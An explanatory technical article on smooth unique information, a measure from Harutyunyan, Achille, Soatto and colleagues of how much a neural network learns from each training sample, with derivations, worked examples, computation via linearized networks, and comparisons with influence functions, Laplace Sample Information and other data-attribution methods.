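# Measuring how much a neural network learns from each training sample: the smooth unique information of Harutyunyan, Achille, Soatto and co-authors

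## Choosing what to measure: information in the weights or in the predictions

Smooth unique information measures how much a single training example changes a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs come close to the labels in a dataset. Each item in the dataset, an input together with its label, is a sample. Some samples change the trained network a lot, while others barely affect it because near-copies elsewhere in the data would have led training to the same result. A score that separates these cases is useful for pruning a dataset or finding wrong labels. It is also relevant to privacy, because a network can only leak information it absorbed in training.

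The measure comes from *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021), which seven researchers at Amazon Web Services presented at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Hrayr Harutyunyan did the work at Amazon while a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. Stefano Soatto is listed last, a place that by custom in the field goes to a senior researcher behind the project. The paper continues earlier work on information in neural networks by Soatto and his co-authors Alessandro Achille and Giovanni Paolini.

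The obvious way to measure how much one sample changed the trained network is to train twice, once on all the data and once in the same way without the sample, and compare the results. Everything below builds on this leave-one-out comparison. The comparison does not specify which difference to measure or in what unit.

### From mutual information to a leave-one-out comparison

Information theory works with probability distributions, so it helps to start with random training. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of samples. If SGD is run many times on the same dataset S, with different random batches each time, the final weights vary. Their distribution is written p(w | S).

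The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence says how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = the average, over draws w from P, of ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from a textbook quantity, the conditional pointwise mutual information between the weights and a sample zᵢ, given the rest of the dataset, S₋ᵢ:

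I(W; zᵢ | S₋ᵢ) = KL( p(w | S) ‖ r(w | S₋ᵢ) )

Here r is the distribution obtained by pooling the weights from many training runs. Each run keeps the other samples fixed and replaces zᵢ with a new draw from the population that the data came from. The formula measures how much the weights trained with the actual zᵢ differ from those that a typical replacement would have produced. The information is unique because conditioning on the other samples, S₋ᵢ, excludes whatever they already supply.

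Nobody can compute r for a real network. It is a distribution over millions of dimensions, and estimating it would take many training runs for each of many replacements, and then all of that again for the next sample. So the paper substitutes the distribution that results from training on S₋ᵢ with the slot left empty:

SI(zᵢ) = KL( p(w | S) ‖ p(w | S₋ᵢ) )

This is the sample information, SI. *Laplace Sample Information* (Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same definition and interprets it in terms of hypothesis testing, as the expected weight of evidence that someone who sees only the final weights has that the sample was in the training set.

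The substitution is justified because SI is an upper bound on the original quantity. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) uses the same fact in geometric form. The distribution with the smallest average KL divergence from the members of a family is always the family's mean. The pooled distribution r is such a mean, so replacing it with another distribution cannot lower the average.

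The 2021 paper writes the inequality for an individual sample, but its proof averages over the samples that might have filled that sample's place in the training set. Harutyunyan's 2023 doctoral thesis, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, restates the result with the average made explicit and adds the technical condition that the leave-one-out distribution must not rule out any weights that the pooled distribution allows.

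An invented example shows that the inequality can fail for a single sample. Suppose that slot i is equally likely to hold either of two samples, and that the model has a single weight. With the first sample, the weight is distributed around 0 with unit variance, as it would be if the slot were empty. The second sample moves the centre to 10. The first sample's SI is 0, but its pointwise mutual information is about 0.69 nats (the logarithm of 2), because one can tell from the weight which sample was present. The inequality holds again when averaged over both samples, with mutual information at 0.69 nats and SI at 25. For someone who wants to know what the network would be like without the first sample, 0 is surely the better answer. It seems fairest to treat SI as a measure in its own right, motivated by mutual information.

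Harutyunyan and colleagues measured the gap on a toy problem. They drew two classes of 40 points each from Gaussian distributions in the plane and fitted a linear regression with SGD, using 200 passes through the data and batches of five. For one point, the unique information was about 1.3 and the SI about 3.0, so the substitution more than doubled the figure. The size of the gap in a deep network is unknown.

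None of these ingredients was new in 2021, as the paper acknowledges. In 2016, Maxim Raginsky and co-authors had defined a notion of information stability as the same conditional mutual information, averaged over all the samples in a dataset and over random draws of the dataset. Feldman and Steinke then averaged the leave-one-out KL divergence over the samples and required a limit on that average to hold for every possible dataset. They proved that if the average never exceeds ε, the algorithm's output carries at most εn nats of information about a dataset of n independent samples, which limits overfitting.

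Both groups wanted a guarantee about an algorithm, so averaging does no harm. Feldman and Steinke point out that an average would make a poor definition of privacy, since an algorithm could protect everyone except one person and still have a low average. Harutyunyan and colleagues report each term of the sum separately.

### Noise that makes the answer finite

In practice there is usually no scatter to compare, because engineers fix the random seed and SGD then returns the same weights every time it runs on the same data. Each distribution is a single point. If removing the sample changes the weights at all, one distribution puts all its probability where the other puts none, and the KL divergence is infinite. If the weights don't change, it is zero. The divergence can take only these two values, so it can't be used to rank samples by how much the network learns from them.

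One solution is to analyse a different training algorithm, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that such algorithms do not match the best results of ordinary training, so the analysis applies less well to the networks people use. They instead leave training unchanged and add the noise afterwards, as a step in the calculation. If w is the vector of weights after training on S, the smoothed version is w + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. The smoothing covariance Σ sets how much noise goes into each direction of weight space.

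The comparison is now between two Gaussian clouds of the same shape with different centres, w with the sample and w₋ᵢ without it, and the KL divergence has a simple closed form:

SI(zᵢ) = ½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ)

With a single weight, this is half the squared shift divided by the variance of the noise, so a shift of one standard deviation gives half a nat and a shift of two gives two nats. The link to mutual information still holds on average, but for a slightly modified algorithm that adds noise after ordinary training. If training already produces a continuous distribution of weights, the formula approaches the unsmoothed SI as the added noise shrinks to zero.

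Researchers had known for decades that disturbing some of a network's weights has little effect on its error. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) used that observation to define information, arguing that a weight carries information about a task to the extent that disturbing it increases the error. They measured the total information in a network, and they insisted that the distribution of the disturbance is arbitrary, "akin to a choice of unit in measuring information".

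One of their figures shows something very close to SI. They trained a convolutional network twice, from the same seed, on two datasets that differed in one example, and plotted both training paths on the loss surface (the loss is the error that training minimizes). The end points were close together relative to the curvature of the surface, which Achille and colleagues took as a hint that SGD was not memorizing that example. The 2021 formula measures the distance between such end points, using Σ to set the scale.

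### From the weights to the predictions

Deep networks usually have far more weights than the data can determine, and the weights can change a lot in some directions without visibly affecting the outputs. Such changes may not matter to people who use the network, so Harutyunyan and colleagues define a second score based on the predictions, the functional sample information (F-SI).

Let f(x) be the output for a new input x after training on everything, and f₋ᵢ(x) the output after training without sample zᵢ. Add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each output, take the KL divergence between the two noisy predictions, and average over new inputs. For deterministic training the result is

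F-SI(zᵢ) = (1 / 2σ²) · E ‖ f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) ‖²

where E stands for the average over x. With σ at 1, F-SI is half the mean squared change in the predictions.

A short calculation connects this to the weights. If removing the sample shifts the weights by a small amount Δ = w − w₋ᵢ, then each output changes by roughly its gradient with respect to the weights, ∇f(x), multiplied by Δ. Squaring and averaging gives

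F-SI(zᵢ) ≈ (1 / 2σ²) Δᵀ F Δ, with F = E[ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ ]

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights change the predictions. As Harutyunyan explains in the thesis, the approximation assumes that the gradients are about the same at w and w₋ᵢ. It is exact for a linearized network, the simplified model that makes these scores practical to compute.

SI measures what the weights store about a sample, while F-SI measures what the network uses. The 2019 paper made a similar distinction with effective information, the part of the information about an input that survives inside the network when noise perturbs the weights. More information may be present, but the trained classifier can't use it. The distinction matters for privacy because someone with a copy of the weights can look for any trace of a sample, while someone who can only send queries sees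 just what reaches the outputs.

F-SI can miss some memorization, however, because it averages over new inputs. Suppose that a network has memorized an odd sample, and that this affects its predictions only on nearly identical inputs. Removing the sample may reverse the prediction on that sample's input but barely change the average. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a closely related measure without the averaging. It is also a KL divergence between predictions with and without a sample, but it is computed at whichever queries the analyst chooses. The paper gets the distributions of predictions by modelling the randomness of training with Gaussian processes, a standard family of random functions.

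In their image experiments, the divergence was largest when the query was the removed sample itself. For networks trained with SGD, the leakage peaked at queries that differed only slightly from that sample. An auditor looking for leaks should therefore query at or near the removed sample. F-SI instead measures how much the sample matters to the network's predictions on new inputs.

### Three samples, worked through

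A small example that can be worked by hand shows how the scores behave. The linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts with both weights at zero. Training samples a and b are identical, with input (1, 0) and label 1. Sample c has input (0, 1) and label 1. Gradient descent on the squared error, with no penalty on weight size, converges to w = (1, 1). We assume that the noise has unit variance throughout, and that 90% of new inputs are (1, 0) and 10% are (0, 1).

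| Removed | Weights afterwards | SI | F-SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| a and b together | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Removing either a or b alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to take the first weight to 1. Without c, the second weight stays at zero. Removing c thus shifts the weights by a distance of 1, which gives an SI of 0.5, but only one new input in ten depends on the second weight, so the F-SI is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Removing a and b together shifts the weights just as far as removing c, but has nine times the effect on the predictions.

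The scores of individual samples do not sum to the score of the group. Samples a and b each score 0, but the pair scores 0.5 on the weights and 0.45 on the predictions. This follows from measuring unique information, and it means that a score of zero does not prove that a sample is worthless. Deleting every zero-scoring sample at once would remove both a and b, and the network would lose the weight used for 90% of the inputs. The definitions extend to groups by leaving out the whole group at once, but a dataset has too many groups to score them all.

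The scores also depend on the training procedure as much as on the sample. If the second weight starts at 1 instead of 0, c becomes superfluous and its SI is 0. If training stops early, when the first weight has reached 0.75, a and b each have an SI of about 0.03 because each copy speeds up training. With only one of them in the data, the weight would have reached 0.5 by then. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept this dependence on architecture, starting point and training length as unavoidable, since a sample can be informative for one algorithm and redundant for another.

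### Which noise, and how much of it

The simplest smoothing covariance is isotropic, Σ = σ²I, with the same amount of noise in every direction. SI is then the squared distance between the two weight vectors, divided by 2σ². But distance in weight space is not very meaningful. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out of it changes the distances without changing any output. The paper also points out that a network's filters differ in size and in importance to the output, so it makes little sense to add the same amount of noise to them all.

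Setting Σ = F⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher matrix, adds more noise in weight directions that have less effect on the predictions. In the three-sample example, F is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1. Smoothing with its inverse lowers the SI of c from 0.5 to 0.05, which equals the F-SI of c. F-SI equals SI with inverse-Fisher smoothing for any linearized network, and the two are approximately equal for an ordinary network. Choosing whether to measure information in the weights or in the predictions is therefore largely a choice of Σ.

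A third candidate takes the noise from training itself. SGD with a constant learning rate never quite comes to rest, because every random batch pulls the weights slightly off the minimum of the loss, and they end up jittering around it. Harutyunyan and colleagues model the jitter as a continuous random process whose long-run distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. Its covariance, the steady-state covariance, solves the equation

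HΣ + ΣHᵀ = (η / b) Λ

where H is the Hessian of the loss (the matrix of its curvatures), η the learning rate, b the batch size and Λ the covariance of the gradients of individual samples. Flat directions of the loss get more noise, and so does everything when the learning rate is high or the batches are small.

They state in Proposition 5.1 that the unsmoothed SI of this jittering algorithm equals the smoothed SI of a deterministic algorithm that returns the exact minimum, if Σ is the steady-state covariance. This is appealing because the noise then comes from the algorithm instead of being chosen by the analyst. However, the assumptions are substantial. The network must be linearized and trained with a squared-error loss and a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point, and Λ must be roughly constant around the minimum.

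The formula also requires that removing the sample leave Σ unchanged. Otherwise the KL divergence has further terms that compare the shapes of the two clouds. Unusually influential samples are the ones we most want to find, and they seem the most likely to change the shape. According to the paper's appendix, Λ lacks full rank when there are more weights than training outputs. This is the normal situation in deep learning. The cloud then has no width in some directions, so Σ has no inverse and the formula needs an extra convention.

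The weight-based score also takes too much computation for large networks. The time to solve for Σ grows with the cube of the number of weights, so ten million weights would require something like 10²¹ operations. When Λ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score reduces to a multiple of ΔᵀHΔ, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook suggested in 1977 for finding influential points in a linear regression. F-SI has almost the same form, but uses the curvature of the loss on held-out data instead of the curvature on the training data. Most of the paper's experiments use F-SI because one can compute it from predictions alone, without handling a matrix the size of the weight space.

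Kaiser and colleagues later dropped the assumption of a shared covariance. They fit one Gaussian to the network trained with the sample and another to the network trained without it, using the inverse of each network's loss curvature as the covariance, and keep the terms that compare the two covariances. Because they treat the loss as a negative log-probability, the curvature also sets the overall amount of noise.

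The 2021 method still doesn't fix the amount of noise. Harutyunyan and colleagues set σ to 1 in F-SI because it only multiplies every score by the same factor. In the three-sample example, cutting σ from 1 to 0.1 raises the SI of c from 0.5 to 50 nats, although c and the model are unchanged. Similarly, with the steady-state covariance, doubling the batch size doubles every score if the minima stay where they are. The scores can therefore rank samples within one network and one choice of noise, but they don't measure the absolute amount of information the network holds about a sample. The ranking also depends on the shape of Σ. With isotropic noise, c ties with the pair of a and b, but with inverse-Fisher noise the pair scores nine times as high as c.

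## Computing the scores without retraining for every sample

Computing exact SI or F-SI scores for n samples takes n + 1 training runs, one on all the data and one with each sample left out. If one run lasts ten minutes, scoring 1,000 images takes about a week. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this by replacing the network with a simpler model whose training has an exact formula. They remove a sample by changing the formula and evaluating it again, so they never have to train the network.

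### A network whose training has a formula

The simpler model is the linearized network. Let w₀ be the starting weights, f₀(x) the output for input x with those weights, and ∇f₀(x) the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The linearized network is

f(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)ᵀ (w − w₀)

The linearized network's output is a linear function of the weights. It can still be a complicated function of the input, because f₀ and its gradient come from the original network. The approximation is good only while the weights stay near w₀, so it suits networks pretrained on a large general dataset. Adapting such a network to a smaller task usually changes the weights only a little.

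In this model, a training step on one sample changes the output for another by an amount that depends on the dot product of their gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, the other output doesn't change. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the matrix Θ of all these dot products among the training samples. With n samples and k outputs per sample, it has nk rows and nk columns.

Suppose that training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², by gradient descent with learning rate η and very small steps. After time t, the weights and the prediction for any input x are

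w_t = w₀ + ∇f₀(X) (Θ + λI)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηt(Θ + λI))) (Y − f₀(X))

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) (Θ + λI)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηt(Θ + λI))) (Y − f₀(X))

X and Y are the training inputs and labels, and Θ(x, X) holds the dot products between the gradient at x and the gradients at the training inputs. The last factor, Y − f₀(X), is the error before training. The factor with the exponential starts at zero and approaches the identity matrix during training, so it describes how much of the correction is complete by time t. With a single sample, no penalty and an initial output of zero, the prediction on that sample is y(1 − e^(−ηθt)), where θ is the squared length of its gradient.

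Harutyunyan notes in the thesis that for gradient descent in discrete steps, one can replace the exponential with a matrix power, which is (I − ηΘ)ᵗ when there is no penalty. The inverse generally exists when the network has far more weights than the training set has outputs. Squared error is an unusual loss for classification, but Like Hui and Mikhail Belkin reported in 2020 that it works as well as the standard loss.

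Implementations should use the formulas above, which come from the 2021 paper's appendix, because the main text contains mistakes. Its formula for the weights omits w₀ and reverses the sign of the error, and its estimate of F-SI omits the square on the change in predictions. The thesis has the same mistakes. The reversed sign doesn't affect the scores, because they depend on squared differences, but the missing square changes them.

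### From the formula to a score

The procedure for F-SI has five steps:

1. Compute the output gradients of the training and validation samples at the starting weights, keeping about 2,000 randomly chosen weight coordinates per layer.
2. Take the dot products that make up Θ and Θ(x, X), and invert Θ (or Θ + λI).
3. Use the formula to predict the outputs on the validation set at training time t.
4. For each training sample, delete its rows and columns from the kernel, update the inverse, and predict the validation outputs again.
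5. Average the squared differences between the two sets of predictions and divide by 2σ².

Using only a random subset of the gradient coordinates in step 1 saves memory. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, has about 25 million weights, so the full gradients of 1,000 samples would fill about 100 gigabytes even if the network had only one output. The kernel requires only the dot products of these gradients, which can be estimated from the subset. Harutyunyan and colleagues sample each layer separately because gradients can differ greatly in size between layers.

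Step 4 is quick because the inverse of the smaller kernel can be computed from the inverse of the full one. If the full inverse is divided into blocks, with B₂₂ for the deleted sample, B₁₁ for the others, and B₁₂ and B₂₁ for the blocks that connect them, the new inverse is B₁₁ − B₁₂B₂₂⁻¹B₂₁. This takes on the order of n²k³ operations, compared with n³k³ for inverting from scratch. If training stops before convergence, the exponential also changes, and it can be recomputed with a similar update to the kernel's eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

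Building the kernel takes on the order of nkd + n²k²d₀ operations, where d is the number of weights and d₀ the number of sampled coordinates, about 10,000. The costs of scoring every sample are then

SI: n(n²k² + C)

F-SI: C + nmk²d₀ + n(mnk² + n²k²)

where m is the number of validation samples and C the cost of one pass through the training data. SI requires the actual change in the weights, so each deleted sample costs another pass through the full network. F-SI requires only kernel entries, and C appears once.

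How hard F-SI is to compute therefore depends heavily on the size of the dataset and hardly at all on the size of the network. With 1,000 samples and one output, the kernel has a million entries. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training samples and ten classes, so its kernel would have 250 billion entries and take up about a terabyte in single precision.

### Two samples by hand

Take a network with two weights, one output and initial outputs of zero. Sample 1 has output gradient (1, 0) and label 1, while sample 2 has gradient (1, 1) and label 0. There is no penalty, and training runs to convergence. The kernel and its inverse are

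Θ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]  Θ⁻¹ = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]

Multiplying the inverse by the labels gives the coefficients (2, −1). Two validation inputs have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the training gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the predictions are 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 − 1 = −1.

To delete sample 2, the update takes the remaining diagonal entry of the inverse, 2, and subtracts the squared off-diagonal entry divided by the deleted diagonal entry, which gives 2 − 1/1 = 1. This is correct because the remaining kernel is the single number 1, whose inverse is 1. Deleting sample 1 instead gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, the inverse of the remaining kernel entry, 2.

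| Training set | Inverse kernel | Validation predictions | F-SI of the deleted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both samples | [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] | 1, −1 | – |
| Without sample 1 | 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Without sample 2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.25 |

With unit noise, F-SI is half the mean squared change in the predictions. Removing sample 1 changes both predictions by 1, so its F-SI is 0.5. Sample 2 has an F-SI of 0.25 because removing it changes only one prediction by 1.

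Sample 2 gets a positive score even though the network's initial output already matched its label, because training on sample 1 alone would have pushed the output for sample 2 up to 1, and including sample 2 in training prevents that. Its score is still zero after a single step of gradient descent, because its error was zero when the step began. With a penalty of λ = 1, the scores of the two samples fall to 0.05 and 0.0125.

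### How well the formula matches real retraining

Harutyunyan and colleagues checked the approximation against leave-one-out retraining on two tasks with 1,000 training samples each: telling handwritten 4s from 9s in the MNIST dataset, and telling cats from dogs in photographs. For every training sample, they retrained the real network without it, measured the squared change in the weights and in the predictions on 1,000 validation samples, and correlated these changes with the estimates from the linearized network.

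They ran the same test on influence functions, the best-known alternative, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had brought to deep learning in 2017. An influence function estimates a sample's effect by reducing its weight in the loss by an infinitesimal amount. The calculation uses the inverse of the loss curvature at the trained weights and assumes that training has converged. The correlations for changes in predictions were:

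| Network | Linearized, no penalty | Influence functions, no penalty | Linearized, λ = 1,000 | Influence functions, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide one-layer network, from scratch (digits) | 0.993 | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Small convolutional network, from scratch (digits) | 0.033 | 0.647 | 0.070 | 0.407 |
| Same convolutional network, pretrained on letters (digits) | 0.875 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 0.954 |
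| ResNet-18, pretrained (cats and dogs) | 0.877 | 0.530 | 0.931 | 0.753 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained (cats and dogs) | 0.895 | 0.715 | 0.519 | 0.506 |

Linearization works well for the wide network and the pretrained ones but fails for the small convolutional network trained from scratch. In theory, very wide networks behave almost like their linearized versions. The small network is not wide, and its weights probably have to move too far from their random starting values for the approximation to hold. Pretraining the same architecture on handwritten letters raises the correlation from 0.033 to 0.875.

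The effect of the penalty, which keeps the weights near their starting point, is harder to explain. Harutyunyan and colleagues write that it generally improves the approximation, but of the ten correlations for weight changes and predictions, five rise with the penalty, four fall and one stays the same. For ResNet-50, the correlation for predictions drops from 0.895 to 0.519.

Influence functions did better than linearization in 7 of the 20 comparisons. Four of these were on the small network trained from scratch, and the other three were of weight changes with the penalty on. Linearization was about 30 times faster. The comparison on photographs may be somewhat unfair to influence functions, because the algorithm that approximates the inverse curvature ran for only 50 steps there, compared with 1,000 on the digits.

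Influence functions have also improved since 2021. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inverse curvature with statistics from weights sampled randomly near the trained ones. This version scales to networks with billions of weights and predicts the results of retraining experiments with state-of-the-art accuracy, so the speed advantage found in 2021 may not hold against current methods.

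These correlations ignore scale, so estimates that were all ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1. The few samples with very high scores can also dominate the result, because most samples have low scores. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore good evidence that the method finds the most influential samples, but weaker evidence that it ranks the rest correctly.

One possible remedy for networks whose weights move far from their starting point is to linearize at the trained weights instead. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) do this in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, so their kernel reflects the features the finished network uses. This requires one full training run. They also compress each gradient by random projection and do the matrix algebra in the compressed space, which avoids a kernel whose size grows with the square of the number of samples.

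Unlike F-SI, their score measures how much the uncertainty about one chosen prediction increases when a group of samples is missing. In their model this uncertainty depends on the inputs but not the labels, so a wrong label does not raise a sample's score. F-SI does depend on labels. In the two-sample example, changing the label of sample 2 from 0 to 1 would lower its F-SI from 0.25 to 0.

### How much the scores depend on the setup

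Even a perfect approximation would give scores for only one training run. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs to measure how similar the scores are across runs. The scores from ResNet-50 and from DenseNet-121, a pretrained network with a quite different design, had a correlation of about 45%, and their top ten lists shared many images. Scores from different training lengths agreed strongly.

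The scores agreed least when the researchers changed only the random initial weights of ResNet-18's final layer, a change most users would consider trivial. A pretrained network needs a new final layer for a new task, and that layer starts with random weights. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.364, with an uncertainty of 0.066. The researchers take such correlations as evidence that F-SI captures something inherent in the sample. That seems right, but a correlation this low also means that most of the variation in a single run's scores comes from the random initial weights.

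Averaging the scores over several starts should make them more consistent. If each score is a stable part plus independent noise, averages over ten starts would correlate at about 0.85 with averages over another ten.

The formula produces plausible scores whether or not the approximation holds, so users should test the approximation on their own network. They can pick perhaps twenty samples across the range of scores, retrain once without each, using the same starting weights and random seed, and compare the real changes in the validation predictions with the estimates. At ten minutes a run, this takes under four hours, instead of a week for the whole set. For a network like the small convolutional one, the real and estimated changes would look unrelated.

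### Laplace Sample Information: retraining a small part of the network

Kaiser and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich reject linearization and go back to retraining. They call linearizing a whole network "a drastic intervention that can make the model fragile" and object that the 2021 method uses too much memory for large datasets.

The memory objection is strong, since CIFAR-10 requires a terabyte. The fragility matters less, because the linearized network only has to predict the effect of deleting a sample, which it mostly does for pretrained networks. Kaiser and colleagues also understate the earlier tests by describing them as limited to two-class datasets of about 1,000 samples. One test had ten classes, and another had 8,200 images.

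Their own score, Laplace Sample Information (LSI), is the version of SI described earlier that gives each of the two Gaussians its own covariance. Taking the covariance from the loss curvature is a classical construction known as the Laplace approximation. With K weights, centres θ and θ₋ᵢ, and covariances Σ and Σ₋ᵢ,

LSI = ½ [ (θ₋ᵢ − θ)ᵀ Σ₋ᵢ⁻¹ (θ₋ᵢ − θ) + tr(Σ₋ᵢ⁻¹Σ) − K + ln(det Σ₋ᵢ / det Σ) ]

The term with θ₋ᵢ − θ is the smoothed SI, with Σ₋ᵢ as the smoothing covariance. The remaining terms compare the covariances of the two Gaussians and cancel out when these are equal.

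A model with a single weight that fits the average of ten numbers shows the relative sizes of the shift and the change of shape. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 10 with all the numbers and 9 after one is removed. If the removed number is 1 away from the average of the others, removing it moves the weight by 0.1. The shift then contributes ½ × 9 × 0.1² = 0.045 nats, and the change of shape contributes only about 0.003.

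Retraining a large network for every sample would still take too much computation, so Kaiser and colleagues retrain only a small one. They pass each image through a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 and train a network with one hidden layer on the resulting features. They call this network a probe and report that it makes the computation at least a thousand times faster. They also keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of its square.

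On one H100 graphics processor, scoring all of CIFAR-10 took about 18 hours, or 1.3 seconds per sample. Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 9,469 images, took about 1.7 hours, and a set of children's chest X-rays about half an hour.

The probe is an approximation too, because deleting a sample cannot change the frozen features. Kaiser and colleagues tested it by ranking 400 CIFAR-10 samples with the probe, and again by retraining all the weights of a network with three convolutional layers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Scores from the diagonal curvature also had a correlation above 0.9 with those from the full matrix. These are good results, but both come from this small network, and a large one might rearrange its features more.

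The Laplace approximation assumes that training has converged, but over 1,000 passes through the data, the ranking of samples changed little after a short warm-up.

Many samples with high LSI scores were mislabelled or did not belong in the dataset. A photograph of a car labelled as a radio and an X-ray of an adult woman in the children's dataset had some of the highest scores. When Kaiser and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 and X-ray samples random wrong labels, those samples had much higher scores on average, and some scored above every correctly labelled sample. Mistakes by human labellers raised the scores less, presumably because people confuse a dog with a deer more often than with an aeroplane.

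They also split CIFAR-10 into thirds by score within each class and trained on each third alone. The low-scoring third was the easiest to fit, but the middle third gave the best test accuracy. The same order appeared when they trained a ResNet-9 from scratch on the thirds the probe had chosen, and the high-scoring third gave the worst test accuracy.

A further experiment trained models with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one sample by capping the size of each sample's gradient and then adding noise. Lower caps reduced the LSI scores and made them more alike, but the noise had no visible effect on them. The privacy guarantee depends on the noise, so a low LSI score does not prove that a sample is safe from exposure.

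Kaiser and colleagues compared LSI with the 2021 method on 1,000 images from three CIFAR-10 classes and found that the two scores correlated only weakly. LSI correlated strongly with a third measure, pointwise sliced mutual information, which estimates information from random one-dimensional projections of the data. The 2021 score hardly correlated with that measure. They attribute these differences to the linearization. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include full retraining as a reference, so it can't show which score is more accurate.

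Their comparison with TRAK, a method that estimates each training sample's effect on each test prediction, is even less informative. They averaged each sample's TRAK values over all test images and found a correlation of 0.15 with LSI. But TRAK values can be positive or negative, so a sample that strongly helps some predictions and hurts others can have an average near zero.

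## Using the scores to find influential, memorized and redundant data

Harutyunyan and colleagues computed F-SI for several datasets and examined the samples with the highest and lowest scores. In all three image datasets, most samples had low scores. The low-scoring digits and pet photographs looked typical and easy, while the high-scoring ones were harder and odder. Among 2,000 film reviews, the low-scoring ones often contained many words with an obvious sentiment, and the high-scoring ones were more nuanced. Longer reviews tended to score slightly lower (a correlation of −0.16), possibly because the network received only the average of each review's word vectors, and averages over many words tend to be similar.

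A high score therefore marks a sample that the rest of the data can't replace. The sample may show a rare disease, in which case it should be kept, or it may have the wrong label, in which case it should be corrected or removed.

### Which data the predictions depend on

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) defines data attribution as scoring each training sample by its contribution to one chosen model output, such as the loss on a particular photograph. In many methods, the score is positive or negative depending on whether the sample helped or hurt.

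F-SI summarizes a sample's effect on all the predictions in one number, so it can't explain why a network mistook a particular cat for a dog. It squares the changes in the predictions, which removes their sign, so a sample that corrects predictions can have the same score as one that spoils them. It then averages the squared changes, so it doesn't show which predictions changed. For example, a sample that changes only one prediction in a hundred, by 1, has an F-SI of 0.005, the same as one that changes every prediction by 0.1.

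The scores are better suited to comparing groups of data. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network to read digits from 500 handwritten MNIST images and 500 colour photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The SVHN images had much higher scores with both a pretrained ResNet-18 and a pretrained DenseNet-121. This makes sense because house numbers vary more in colour, typeface and background. But half of the validation images were also house numbers. The SVHN images would probably be much less useful to a network that will only read handwriting, so anyone comparing data sources this way should first make the validation set resemble the intended use.

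F-SI can also help identify groups that have too few samples. In iCassava, a set of photographs of diseased cassava leaves, images from the rare classes had higher scores on average. Harutyunyan points out in the thesis that rarity might not be the cause, since the classes could differ in other ways. The researchers therefore built a dataset with controlled group sizes of 4,000 deer, 4,000 dogs and 200 cats. The task was to tell pets from deer, so cats and dogs had the same label. The cats had higher scores on average. Cats may simply be harder to recognize, though, so a run with 200 dogs and 4,000 cats would have made the result more convincing.

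Copies of a sample lower each other's F-SI, which is a weakness in every use of the score. Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, avoids this by averaging a sample's contribution over many subsets of the training data. In the three-sample example from the first section, the copies a and b each had an F-SI of 0, while c, the only sample of its kind, had 0.05. Suppose instead that we add the samples in random order and credit each one with the change it makes. Sample a comes before b half the time and then gets 0.45, and otherwise gets 0, so its average is 0.225. Sample b has the same average and c still gets 0.05, so the copies now rank above c.

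Both rankings are reasonable. Leave-one-out scores suit someone about to delete a single sample, and Shapley values suit someone dividing a payment among data suppliers. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest averaging unique information over random subsets as future work. The usual obstacle is the amount of computation, since Shapley estimators have to train many models, as Li and colleagues note.

Tailor and colleagues deal with copies by scoring whole groups of samples. A group's score is how much the uncertainty about one prediction rises when the group is missing. They build the group one sample at a time, taking into account the samples already in it, so a second copy adds little.

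To test it, they took test inputs that a network classified correctly, removed the highest-ranked training samples of the same class, retrained, and counted how many predictions became wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, their methods caused more errors than any competing method at every group size. On CIFAR-10, their methods only narrowly beat TRAK. On a language task with the model BERT, a modern influence function did better for small groups.

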